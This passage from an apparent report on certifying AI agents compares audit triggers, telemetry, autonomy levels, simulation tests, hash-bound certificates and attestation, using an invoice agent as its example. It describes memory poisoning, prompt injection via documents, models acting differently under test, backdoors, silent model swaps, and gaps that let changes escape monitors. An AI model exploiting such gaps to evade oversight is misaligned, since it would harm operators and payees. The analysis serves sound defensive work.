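| 2. Open network access | Notice | A new audit, if network access counts as a tool permission |
| 3. Dispute skill | Notice | A new audit, if the skill comes with new tool permissions |
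| 4. Rewritten tool description | Perhaps nothing | The company can't give notice of a change it doesn't know about |
| 5. Permission to release payments | New audit | Notice or nothing, if only the agent's own list of tools counts |
| 6. Higher approval limit | Notice | A new audit, if the limit counts as part of the tool's permissions |

The draft handles change 5 better than AIUC-1 because AIUC-1 doesn't name permissions among the changes a company must approve. But the company has to look for "tool permissions" in the payment system as well as in the agent's own settings.

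On the most natural reading of the rule, a new model version would not require a new audit. Neither would a switch to another provider's model, as long as the agent kept its credentials, tools, memory and role. This is the weakest part of the rule. In Li and colleagues' tests, switching models in one harness raised the attack success rate more than fivefold. Moving from one version of a model to the next may have a much smaller effect, but the company can't know that until someone tests the new version.

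The memory trigger also would not lead to a new audit after memory-poisoning attacks like those in Red Hat's test, because these attacks change what the agent remembers without changing how its memory works.

### The case for a high threshold

The Alliance set a high threshold for new audits to avoid burdening routine updates. For example, suppose the invoice agent gets a harness update every two weeks, a new version of a tool or skill every month and a new model version every quarter. That makes 42 updates a year. If each required a three-week audit, the company would need 126 weeks of audits every year.

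A stricter rule could also make the agent less safe. A company that discovers a hole in its sandbox, like the name look-ups in Red Hat's test, should close it immediately. If the repair required a new audit or voided its certificate, the company would have a reason to wait. Schemes that invalidate a certificate after any change also face this problem.

But the updates also carry a risk, even if most are harmless. If each of the 42 has a 2% chance of changing the agent's behaviour in a way that matters, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.98^42, or about 57%. The certifier would learn of that update from a notice, possibly a month late, in which the operator described it as routine because they believed it was.

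The four triggers all concern what an agent can reach, what it keeps or how it relates to other systems. An auditor can find such changes by reading documents and settings, so the rule is easy to apply. But the rule doesn't require an audit for a new model version. The effects of that change are much harder to judge from documents, and only a test can assess them.

A short retest after a model update would be a sensible compromise. The tester could run a fixed set of scenarios overnight and order a full audit only if the results were worse. AIUC's advice to banks allows a similarly limited reassessment. The retest would miss attacks outside the fixed set, but it would catch a large general decline before the agent handled any invoices with the new model.

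The draft sets a high threshold for retesting, so its safety depends on telemetry catching any update that was wrongly treated as routine.

### What telemetry can and cannot detect

Telemetry works best for events that should never happen, because a single record can trigger an alert without any statistics. If the invoice agent releases a payment, for example, one record in the payment system is enough. After change 2, one record of a connection to an address outside the approved four is also enough.

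Even these alerts come only when the agent uses its new power. If the agent releases a payment because of a forged invoice after change 5, the alert comes at the same time as the loss.

A gradual decline takes longer to detect. Suppose four of every 100 invoices don't match an order, and the agent rejects all four. A new model version then misses half of them. Average rejections fall from four a day to two, but the daily count normally varies by about two, so no single day looks unusual. After 20 working days, the agent has rejected about 40 invoices, compared with a baseline of 80, give or take nine. The decline is now obvious, but the agent has already drafted about 40 payments that it should have refused.

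Some failures don't change any of these counts. A tally of tool calls counts a draft with an attacker's account number the same way as any other draft. If the agent puts ledger data into a query to the company register, the telemetry shows an approved tool contacting an approved server. To detect either failure, a monitor has to read the content of the agent's actions. Many companies would be reluctant to send their suppliers' invoices to an outside monitor, so they might supply only totals.

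AI software could read the content on the company's own machines and report only the problems it finds, but if real failures are rare, most of those reports could be false alarms. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 leads to a real failure, and the software catches every failure but also flags 1% of the correct cases. For every 1,000 invoices, it would flag one real failure and about ten correct cases. Someone at the company would have to check all 11 before anyone could decide whether the agent should be "under review".

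The baseline can also contain faults, which telemetry will not detect because it measures only departures from the baseline. For example, if the invoice agent has skipped the check for duplicate payments since its first day, skipping it will never cause an alert. The initial audit therefore has to find such faults, and the results of *CXBench* suggest that they could be common.

Finally, the operator controls the systems that produce the telemetry and has a commercial interest in a clean entry. A broken or altered feed can look like an agent with nothing to report. The monitor should therefore treat missing data as an alert and compare the feed with records from outside the agent, such as the bank's list of payments.

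Several of these weaknesses matter less if the telemetry also covers the configuration. The company's software could send the agent's current permissions in the payment system once a day, along with a hash (a short code that changes whenever the text does) of each tool description. Changes 4 and 5 would then show up within a day, even if the agent's behavior had not yet changed.

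## Certifying an agent's autonomy in a stated environment

AIUC-1 and the Alliance's draft both address how safely an agent works. An autonomy certificate would be narrower, covering only how much the agent does without involving anyone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed such certificates in an essay, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), but did not pilot them. A 2026 proposal would instead certify an agent that passes enough simulated tasks. Both proposals assume that a sample of tasks can show how much an agent will do on its own in real work.

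### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user. The user is whoever requests the agent's services, and can be another agent. They distinguish autonomy from capability, since a very capable agent may still have to ask its user before every step. They also distinguish it from agency, the capacity to act, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

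The levels follow from the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | Control the agent must provide | An invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and calls the agent or approves its actions | The clerk processes invoices and asks the agent to look up orders |
| L2 | Collaborator | Either can hand work to the other, and both can see progress | The clerk takes the difficult invoices and can take over any other |
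| L3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent processes invoices and asks how to treat an unusual supplier |
| L4 | Approver | The user approves consequential actions and can set the conditions for asking | The agent does everything except release the payment |
| L5 | Observer | An emergency off switch | The agent pays invoices and the clerk can read the log |

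The invoice agent starts at L4. It reads, matches and drafts without help, and a clerk approves the one consequential action.

After change 5, the agent can release payments itself. In Feng and colleagues' terms, this increases its agency, and its autonomy depends on whether it still asks for approval. But an autonomy certificate states the agent's maximum autonomy, so an examiner should assume that the agent will use this permission. It then lacks the approval step that L4 requires, but it doesn't quite fit L5 either, because a manager still approves large invoices. The scale has no level for an agent that acts without approval while a person watches and can step in. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) includes such a level, at which a person can interrupt the agent and reverse its actions. The invoice agent might not qualify, because a payment to a fraudster is hard to reverse.

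Users can also change the level in practice while the agent stays the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still supervising it, but by observing rather than approving each action. A certificate that puts an agent at L4 therefore has to specify the approval setting, or it will be wrong for many of the agent's users.

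### The autonomy case

The certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its operating environment. Other developers and agents could read it. For example, someone combining agents from several suppliers could see that all of them are L1 and will wait for someone else to assign the work.

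To get a certificate, the developer gives the issuer a working agent in a private test deployment, along with an autonomy case. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a stated use. In it, the developer argues that the agent operates at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. For the invoice agent, the developer could argue that no payment goes out without a clerk's approval because only staff accounts can release one. The evidence would be the payment system's permissions and a set of test runs. The issuer then runs its own private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case.

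Feng and colleagues suggest that government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, or companies could issue certificates. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares similar options for agents that work inside people's accounts on digital platforms. A platform knows its own systems best but may use safety rules to keep out competitors. A government has less of a conflict of interest but may update its standards too slowly. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight when the platform competes with the agent's maker.

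Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that sets an agent's level by the help it needs to reach a chosen success rate. The agent first works alone and counts as L5 if it reaches that rate. Otherwise a standby user joins in, at first only to approve or reject, then to advise, and so on down the scale until the agent reaches the rate.

This could help a developer choose a level to aim for, but it is a poor test of a maximum because it makes the level depend on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose the required success rate is 90%, and an agent that pays invoices without asking gets 80% of them right, so it fails the first round. If a clerk's approvals raise its success rate to 92%, it is rated L4, even though it would still pay without asking if nobody stopped it. A less competent agent can therefore get a safer-looking level. An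 issuer should instead count the actions an agent takes without the approval its level requires, whether or not they turn out well.

The standby user can also be an AI, which may distort the result. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found that the simulated ones made tasks easier and inflated agents' success rates.

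### When the certificate needs renewal

A change to either the specification or the environment can alter how an agent deals with its user. For example, a new tool that can edit a database creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. Feng and colleagues therefore require the developer to repeat the whole procedure after such a change, with an updated agent and autonomy case.

| Change | What it alters | Likely result |
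|---|---|---|
| 1. New model version | Specification | Renewal |
| 2. Open network access | Environment | Renewal |
| 3. Dispute skill | Specification, since the skill adds instructions | Renewal |
| 4. Rewritten tool description | Specification | Renewal, if the company finds out |
| 5. Permission to release payments | Environment, or specification if that includes permissions | Renewal, and L4 no longer fits |
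| 6. Higher approval limit | Perhaps neither, since L4 lets the user set conditions for approval | Perhaps none |

This rule is much broader than the Alliance's, which on its most natural reading requires a new audit only for change 5. It is also much harder to comply with, because an agent with 42 updates a year would need almost as many renewals. Feng and colleagues allow a faster procedure for minor updates, but they don't define "minor" or say who decides. They also don't propose any monitoring, so changes 4 and 5 could go unnoticed.

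The stated environment should include the people in it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists eight assumptions behind test evidence, including that a human supervisor has the awareness, authority and time to intervene. If the company halves its finance team, the remaining clerk may start to approve drafts without reading them. The agent would still be certified at L4, and its manifest would be unchanged.

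### Certification by simulation

An issuer also has to decide which tasks to test. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose generating them from an ontology, a structured description of the concepts, roles and rules in a line of business that software can read. An ontology for the invoice agent would define invoices, orders and payments, list who may release a payment, and contain the rule that invoices above £10,000 go to a manager. For each regulation, software writes at least two tests, one in which the agent should apply the regulation and one in which it should detect a violation. If a rule contains a number, the software adds tests on either side of it, such as invoices for £9,999 and £10,001. It also generates attacks and tests of business calculations.

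The ontology also helps define the agent's "operational envelope", which is the actions it may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety properties and regulations it must respect, and its autonomy level. Tuan and Sanyal use their own autonomy scale, from L0 (a person approves every action) to L3 (the agent acts alone and reports afterwards). A certificate has to specify its scale, because the same agent can be at different levels on different scales. The invoice agent is at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale but would be at L0 on Tuan and Sanyal's if only payments count as actions.

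The agent then runs through the tests, and a language model judges its responses. The share of tests it passes determines the verdict:

| Pass rate | Verdict | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | Approved | Allowed |
| 0.80 to below 0.95 | Conditional | Needs approval from an authorised person |
| Below 0.80 | Rejected | Blocked |

The resulting "Trust Certificate" applies to one combination of agent code, model version and ontology version, and a change to any of them invalidates it. Change 1 would invalidate the certificate, and so would change 6 if the £10,000 limit is in the ontology. Changes 2 and 3 would invalidate it only if the agent's code includes its network settings and skills. Change 4 would leave it valid because the change happens on an outside server.

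Change 5 would too. The envelope lists permitted actions, but the list comes from the ontology's description of the agent's role, not from the payment system. After the administrator widens the credential, the envelope would still allow only drafting, and nothing would show that the agent can now do more.

### What the pilot tested

Tuan and Sanyal's pilot compared four ways of writing tests. A language model wrote them from the agent's role and industry, either alone or combined with user personas, passages of text from the ontology, or the structured ontology. It produced 60 sets of 30 tests for five settings: financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. Tuan and Sanyal checked how many of 125 legal requirements the tests covered and whether they detected 25 faults planted in agents' instructions.

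Tests from the structured ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for personas, about 41% for role and industry alone, and about 45% for passages of text. Only the advantage over personas was statistically significant, and the ontology came first in two of the five settings. Two other models also wrote better tests with the ontology than with personas. The ontology made tests more specific to their industry.

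The ontology's tests gave no clear advantage in finding faults. In the main experiment, they detected 40% of the planted faults when run, the lowest of the four methods. An agent could therefore pass such a set of tests and still have a serious fault. The coverage of 48.3% is also far below the 95% that Tuan and Sanyal require for a valid certificate.

The pilot tested ways of writing tests but did not test the certificate. The software for running the simulations and the gate that blocks rejected agents are only proposed designs. Tuan and Sanyal call the 0.95 and 0.80 thresholds illustrative, and report that no agent in the pilot reached 0.95. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge, and one author designed both the ontology and the list of requirements used to assess it. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform.

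### Problems with a pass rate

The verdict counts all failures equally, so an invoice agent that passes 95 of 100 tests is "approved" even if it releases a payment without authority in the other five. *AI-GRACE* (2026) warns that an overall accuracy score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors. This rule also conflicts with Tuan and Sanyal's own envelope, whose safety properties must hold every time.

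In Tuan and Sanyal's motivating example, a Vietnamese bank used an agent, alongside its normal process, to check new customers against sanctions lists. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list because a faulty setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. That would be a test score of about 93%, which counts as "conditional", so a person could still approve the agent. Tuan and Sanyal credit their simulation gate with finding the fault, which seems inconsistent with their description of the gate as a proposed design.

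Small samples also make the verdict unreliable near a threshold. With 30 tests, the size of each set in the pilot, an agent needs at least 29 passes for approval. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% would be approved 18% of the time, while one with a true rate of 96% would be rejected about a third of the time. The choice of simulated user adds more uncertainty. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing only the simulated user moved agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points, enough to lower a rate of 96% to 87%.

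A certifier can allow for chance by requiring a margin. Zhang and Xu show that the more confident a certifier wants to be in a noisy test, the stricter the effective standard becomes. An agent would have to pass 99 of 100 independent tests to show with 95% confidence that its true pass rate is at least 0.95.

### Separate certificates for separate tasks

Zhang and Xu argue that certification should be specific to a task. Under their proposal, a platform could no longer refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated. The certificate would give the agent protected access to someone's account, so its scope matters. Permission to compare products should not include permission to pay, and permission to summarise messages should not include permission to send them. The requirements would be stricter for taking action than for handling information, and stricter still if the action is irreversible,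 involves significant money or could harm other people.

Under this approach, the invoice agent could have one certificate for matching invoices and another for drafting payments. After change 5, a supplier could see that nobody had certified the agent to release payments. The company also couldn't use the agent's good record at matching invoices as evidence that it can safely pay them.

However, this works only if permissions can be divided in the same way. An email assistant certified only for drafting may have a Gmail credential that also permits sending. Certifying tasks separately can also miss harmful combinations, such as reading the ledger and emailing suppliers, so a certifier would have to review all of an agent's tasks together.

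Khan and Kumar K S propose a similar division for coding agents. An agent would earn its autonomy level separately for each class of task and automatically lose it if later results got worse, for instance after a model upgrade.

Zhang and Xu support their proposal with an economic model in which certification usually does better than giving either the platform or the user full control. In their two worked examples, most of the benefit comes from greater investment in agents and very little directly from lower risk. They chose the model's values to illustrate the mechanism, so the results are not evidence that task certificates make agents safer.

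### Whether simulated tasks can establish a maximum

The best evidence that tests can predict behaviour in service comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in 20 categories and compared the predicted rates with the rates after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. In the worst case for GPT-5.4, one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, occurring in 35.2 per 100,000 replies rather than 1.7. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one.

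Forecasts like these can show whether a problem is common, but a maximum autonomy level is a claim that something doesn't happen. Suppose tests predict one unauthorised payment per 100,000 invoices. At 100 invoices per working day, that is about one every four years, but if the true rate is 21 times as high, it is one every ten weeks. The invoice agent would also be harder to predict, because the main forecasts concerned chat replies and a new agent has no past conversations to replay.

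An agent that succeeds in a simulation may not succeed in the real environment. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated simulated tasks in real smart homes and found that a device's reported state could differ from its observable effect. Similarly, a payment system might accept a payment that the bank later rejects. Their method can "abstain" when a simulated pass isn't good enough evidence, an option that Tuan and Sanyal's three verdicts don't include.

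A more basic objection is that a model may behave differently when it can tell a test from real work. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that misbehaves only when its input has a certain feature. If that feature is rare in tests but common in real use, a tester who sees only inputs and outputs learns little about the real risk. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since the feature could be a kind of invoice missing from the test data. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that such tests can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that chose not to use it.

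Feng and colleagues don't address this objection. Tuan and Sanyal accept that simulation gives statistical confidence but no guarantee. They propose adding a live monitor and mathematical checks of short sequences of actions, but tested neither. Williams and colleagues partly answer the objection by using real conversations, in which their models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in normal use. An issuer can also measure whether models can distinguish tests from real work. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the issuers Feng and colleagues suggest, studied this using records of its own staff's work with Claude Code (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

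An issuer can avoid this problem for the most important claim about the invoice agent, which is that it can't release a payment. Before change 5, the payment system would block any attempt, whether or not the model recognised a test. The autonomy case can rely on the agent's payment permissions for as long as someone checks that they haven't changed. Sampling is still necessary for behaviour that depends on the model's judgement, because no permission can make an L3 agent notice that a supplier is unusual and consult the clerk.

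## Certificates bound to an exact model and tool set

The claim that the invoice agent can't release payments holds only while someone keeps checking its permissions, and people forget to check. Software could do some of the checking. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) proposes a digital certificate that stops working as soon as an agent's tools differ from those listed in the certificate. An ordinary identity certificate stays valid even if the agent later acquires new tools, a weakness Zhou calls the capability-identity gap.

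### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, which Zhou uses, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and a tiny change gives a very different one. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code, so if two codes match, the texts almost certainly match.

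A hash doesn't show who approved a text, because anyone can compute one. To show who approved it, the approver adds a digital signature. The approver keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software signs the text with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If somebody changes the text afterwards, the check fails. The signature doesn't show whether the signer read the text, or how carefully.

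### What the certificate contains

Zhou's certificate extends X.509, the format of the identity documents that FIOR's gateway issues to agents. It is therefore primarily a credential, and it is evidence of the agent's fitness only if the person who signs it has examined the agent.

| Field | What it records | Possible entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent, its public key, and whoever authorised it | Invoice agent, authorised by the head of finance |
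| Model binding | Provider, model name and version | The provider's model, version 4.1 |
| Skills manifest | A name, version, hash and permissions for each entry | Five entries, including "payment drafting, create drafts only" |
| Trust constraints | The most sensitive credentials the agent may use, how far it may delegate, which models it may run and how often it may make calls | The drafting credential, no delegation, model 4.1 only, 60 calls a minute |
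| Reproducibility commitment | How closely the agent's output should match if someone runs it again | Similar but not identical |
| Validity | Start and end dates | 1 to 30 November |
| Signature | The issuer's signature over the other fields | Signed with the head of finance's key |

Zhou's "skills" are mostly tools, but a company could list packaged instructions the same way. The invoice company would have to do this for the rule to cover its new dispute skill.

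The trust constraints matter most when agents create other agents. Every chain of certificates starts with a person or an organisation, and each certificate must be at least as restrictive as the one above it. For example, an agent that may only draft payments can't authorise a helper to release them. The permitted depth of delegation also shrinks by at least one at every step, so a chain can't grow forever.

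### The access rule

An agent gets access only if the hash of its current skills manifest equals the hash in its certificate:

SHA-256(current manifest) = SHA-256(certified manifest)

The software first puts both lists into a standard order and format, so that the same tools in a different order don't look like a change. It also checks that the signatures lead back to a trusted issuer, that the credential isn't too sensitive for this agent, and that nobody has revoked the certificate. In Zhou's prototype, verifying a certificate takes 97 microseconds.

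The invoice agent's manifest has five entries: the matching skill, the mailbox reader, the ledger lookup, the payment-drafting tool and the company-register lookup. The hash of this list begins 7c1e (an invented value), and the head of finance signs a certificate that contains the hash.

Then someone installs the dispute skill. The list now has six entries, and its hash begins b093. When the agent next requests to use its service account, the software computes the hash and refuses because it doesn't match. The rule compares the whole list, so the agent loses access to the mailbox and the ledger as well as to the payment system, even if the new skill is harmless.

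To restore access, an authorised person has to reauthorise the agent. The head of finance might ask a colleague to compare the dispute skill with the policy and the matching skill, and to run tests where the comparison leaves doubt. If the results are good, the head of finance signs a new certificate with the new hash and revokes the old one. If they are bad, the company removes the skill, which restores the list's original hash, and the old certificate works again.

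The agent processes nothing during this review, so at 100 invoices per working day, a three-day review would leave 300 waiting. The company can avoid almost all of this delay by reviewing the skill on a test copy and getting the new certificate before installing the skill. An unplanned change would still stop the agent during the review.

All of this depends on an accurate list of current tools. Zhou's algorithm takes that list as input, and if the agent's own harness supplies it, a compromised harness can supply the old list. Zhou's demonstration therefore puts a separate proxy between the agent and its tool servers, where it can check the tools the servers offer. Such a proxy wouldn't detect a skill that the agent loads from its own disk, so for the dispute skill the company would still have to trust the harness or add another check.

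### The six changes under the rule

| Change | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New model version | Access continues | The certificate names the old version, but the access check compares tools, not models |
| 2. Open network access | Access continues | No field covers the runtime |
| 3. Dispute skill | Access stops | The manifest has a new entry, if the company lists packaged skills |
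| 4. Rewritten tool description | Uncertain | It depends on whether the hash covers the plain-language description |
| 5. Permission to release payments | Access continues | The payment system can change the permission without changing the manifest |
| 6. Higher approval limit | Access continues | No field covers the policy |

This is the strictest rule so far for anything on the list, yet it clearly stops the agent after only one of the six changes. Change 4, the rewritten tool description, is the most surprising gap because it is the sort of silent change that worries Zhou. The company-register tool runs on somebody else's server, and for such tools Zhou hashes the name, the version and the technical format of requests and replies. The hash may or may not cover the sentence that tells the model when to use the tool.

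The company can close most of these gaps by listing more in the manifest. It could add hashes of the system prompt, the sandbox settings, the file that contains the approval limit, and the full text of each tool description. For change 5, the software would have to fetch the account's permissions from the payment system each time, because a copy in the manifest would still show "create drafts only" after the permissions changed. Each addition is also one more item whose change could stop the agent on a busy day.

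### What the hash leaves out

For an open-source tool, the manifest contains a hash of the source code, so an attacker who replaces the code changes the hash even if the name and version stay the same. The company can't hash the code of the company-register tool because it never sees it. The firm that runs the server could start recording every query or returning false entries without changing the hash.

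Zhou expects a second mechanism, replay, to catch changes of this kind when they alter the agent's behaviour, but it may not catch false entries. If a checker reruns the model on a false reply from the log, the model will produce the same draft as before, and if the checker queries the register again, the altered tool will answer.

Zhou deliberately leaves the agent's memory, its users' preferences and its conversations out of the hash. These change all the time, so a certificate that covered them would fail after every conversation. But in Red Hat's test, some attacks that plant text in an agent's memory worked at every level of protection. If an attacker planted a note saying that a supplier has a new bank account, the invoice agent's hash would still be 7c1e.

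The manifest also describes some tools much better than others. A reviewer can work out nearly everything the ledger lookup does from its entry. The entry for a tool that runs code shows only that the agent can run code, including code it downloads later. Zhou calls such capabilities unbounded and recommends a sandbox or live monitoring for them.

### Silent changes by the model's provider

The model binding has the same weakness as the entry for a closed tool. It records the provider's name for the model, and the provider could change what runs under that name, for example by substituting a cheaper, compressed copy. Change 1 comes with a new version number, but the company would have no sign of a silent change, and an auditor who compared the manifest with the provider's settings would find that they match.

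Zhou proposes rerunning the model. A checker takes an input from the agent's log, gives it to the declared model with the same settings, and compares the new output with the recorded one. An agent can commit to identical output, to output above a stated level of similarity, or to nothing. An agent that commits to nothing loses access to one tier of sensitive credentials, because nobody can check it afterwards.

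The difficulty is that a model often answers the same question differently, even when the operator turns its random variation down to zero. Zhou measured this with nine models from seven providers on 100 prompts. The score is the share of positions at which two outputs have the same character:

| Outputs compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with itself | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with itself | 0.823 |
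| GPT-4.1 with itself | 0.617 |
| Kimi K2.5 with itself | 0.169 |
| GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini | 0.251 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.192 |
| Models from different providers | 0.114 |

Replay would work well for Claude Haiku 4.5 but badly for Kimi K2.5, whose repeated answers match each other less closely than GPT-4.1's answers match those of its smaller version. Kimi K2.5 reasons at length before it answers, and Zhou attributes the variation to this reasoning. Most leading models of late 2026 also work this way, so the check may be weaker for them than the averages suggest. The score also penalizes small differences heavily, because one extra word near the start of an answer shifts every later character.

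Zhou puts the chance that a substitute model's output passes a single check at about 2%, but the paper's own accuracy figures imply a much higher rate. At the best threshold for this score, Zhou reports an F1 score of 0.873 and a Youden index of 0.572, which both measure how well a test separates two groups. Given the number of comparisons, these figures imply that about 29% of outputs from other providers' models would pass and about 14% of the genuine model's outputs would fail.

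If the results are independent, ten checks would still expose most substitutes. But the genuine model would also fail at least one of the ten about 78% of the time, and Zhou's procedure reports a violation after any single failure. A checker should instead count the failures and compare the total with what is normal for the genuine model.

The invoice agent is also a hard case because two models that both read an invoice correctly will draft the same payment, so the output can't be used to tell which model ran. In Zhou's data, models were hardest to tell apart on structured output of this kind and easiest on mathematical reasoning. The test set for the invoice agent should therefore include inputs on which models tend to differ, such as ambiguous or malicious invoices.

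A replay can also miss a model change made before the original run. If the provider replaced the model in March and the checker replays an April invoice in May, both runs use the replacement and the outputs match. Zhou advises companies to negotiate access to the original version for replays. A company without such an agreement can save a set of inputs and outputs on the day the certifier tests the agent, then run the same inputs every week and compare the outputs. This might reveal a change made after that day.

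The calculation used for attack tests also applies to replays. If all 50 replays match, Zhou can be 99% confident that the model diverges on at most about 9% of inputs, which for the invoice agent could be nine invoices a day. The calculation has the same weakness here, because a model altered to misread one supplier's invoices could pass all 50 replays if none used an invoice from that supplier. Zhou reports that replay easily detected models with a backdoor added by further training, but expects that subtler substitutions could escape detection.

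Hardware can provide stronger evidence by proving which program ran, but Zhou notes that most providers of hosted models don't offer this. A mathematical proof of the model's whole computation is also possible, but it takes about two minutes per interaction.

### Five attacks on a research assistant

Zhou tested the complete system on a research assistant in which a coordinator assigns work to specialist agents. One run with five agents took about 8.7 seconds, including seven calls to a language model. Checking certificates, comparing hashes and writing signed log entries added 10.8 milliseconds, or 0.12%. With 20 agents, these steps added 48.3 milliseconds.

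So the access rule is fast enough to apply to every call. But the figure doesn't include replays. Each replay takes about 1.2 seconds because the model has to answer again, and replaying all seven calls would nearly double the run time.

Zhou then staged five attacks on the five-agent version:

- A tool server offered an extra tool for writing files.
- One agent secretly ran Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.
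- An agent tried to delegate work to an agent without a certificate.
- An attacker altered a record in the log.
- False search results spread from one agent to the next.

The system detected all five attacks and raised no false alarms in 100 runs without an attack. Two existing standards, OAuth 2.1 for granting access and OpenTelemetry for recording what software does, detected none. A later version of the paper reports seven detections out of seven.

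If the five attacks were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, this result would be consistent with a system that misses up to 45% of attacks. For seven out of seven, the figure is 35%. But Zhou picked attacks that the system's mechanisms address. An extra tool always changes the hash, so repeating the first attack a hundred times would provide no new evidence. The comparison with OAuth is similarly unsurprising, since OAuth isn't designed to detect altered logs.

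"Detected" also covers attacks caught at different stages. The hash check blocked the extra tool before the agent could use it, whereas the log helped an investigator trace the false search results to their source after they had spread. None of the five attacks planted a note in an agent's memory, changed a closed tool without changing its description, or widened a permission in another system. The experiment shows that the mechanisms work as intended, but it can't show how often a real attacker would get around them.

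### Skills that an agent may not alter

An agent that can write files may be able to rewrite its own instructions. Zhou's rule would detect the change when the agent next asked for access, if the manifest includes the skill's contents. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a rule to stop it earlier. Once the runtime has loaded a skill, the agent may not edit the skill, add to its manifest or raise its trust level for the rest of the session. Otherwise, an agent could load a verified skill, rewrite it, and keep working under the old approval.

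The runtime treats any attempt to change a loaded skill, even an indirect one, as an irreversible action that a person must approve or refuse. The log records the decision and hashes of the skill before and after the edit. An approved edit counts as a new skill, which someone must verify before the next session.

Suppose the invoice agent finds that its matching skill rejects every invoice from an American supplier because the supplier writes the month before the day. The agent tries to add a line to the skill. The edit may be sensible, and the clerk may approve it, but a badly worded line could make the agent accept invoices with the wrong date, so the company verifies the new version before the agent uses it.

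Metere also freezes the set of loaded skills. To add the dispute skill, the company has to restart the runtime, which then repeats all its checks. An agent that writes a new skill for itself can't use it straight away either.

Metere distinguishes four levels of verification for skills. A skill starts as "unverified", even if it has a valid signature, and a person must approve each irreversible action the agent takes while using it. It becomes "declared" when a trusted signer has examined it and vouches that it does only what its manifest lists, and "tested" when it has also passed adversarial tests. The highest level, "formal", requires a mathematical proof that software can check, and Metere calls it aspirational.

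For the tests, Metere compares the log with what happened in the world. Every effect must match an approved entry in the log, and every entry that reports a completed action must match an effect. A payment draft without an entry means something bypassed the runtime. The comparison can't show whether an approved draft had the right account number.

The rule protects the text of a skill, but not any material it tells the agent to read. If the dispute skill tells the agent to follow guidelines on a supplier's web page, the supplier can change the agent's behaviour without touching the skill. Metere lists prompt injection through such documents among the threats. The proposal draws on the open-source software enclawed, and Metere works for a company of the same name. Metere presents the adversarial evaluation as a sketch, so there is little evidence yet of how well the scheme works.

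### TRACE and evidence from hardware

An administrator who controls the machine can defeat any of these checks by running an altered harness that reports the approved hash. Hardware attestation makes this much harder. A processor with a built-in secret key hashes the software when it starts and signs the result. The altered harness would have a different hash, and it can't forge the signature because no software can read the key.

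In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced that it had received TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a specification for evidence of this kind. OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing environments, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

*Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a TRACE record links the runtime environment, the software that ran, the policies in force, the data's classification and the tools the agent used. TRACE draws on AMD processors' ability to encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that even the cloud company's administrators cannot read it. The package page for agentrust-io's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) also lists an inventory of the model's components and a transcript of tool calls.

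TRACE takes its division of roles from an existing internet standard. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. For the invoice agent, the attester would be the server that runs the harness. The verifier could be a service that holds the certified values, and the relying party could be a supplier or the payment system.

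TRACE covers the runtime and the policy, so it could reveal some changes that Zhou's hash misses. It would show open network access (change 2) if the record includes the sandbox settings, and the £25,000 limit (change 6) if the record includes the rule for large invoices. Somebody still has to compare the record with the certified values, because a signed record is valid even if the policy it records is the wrong one.

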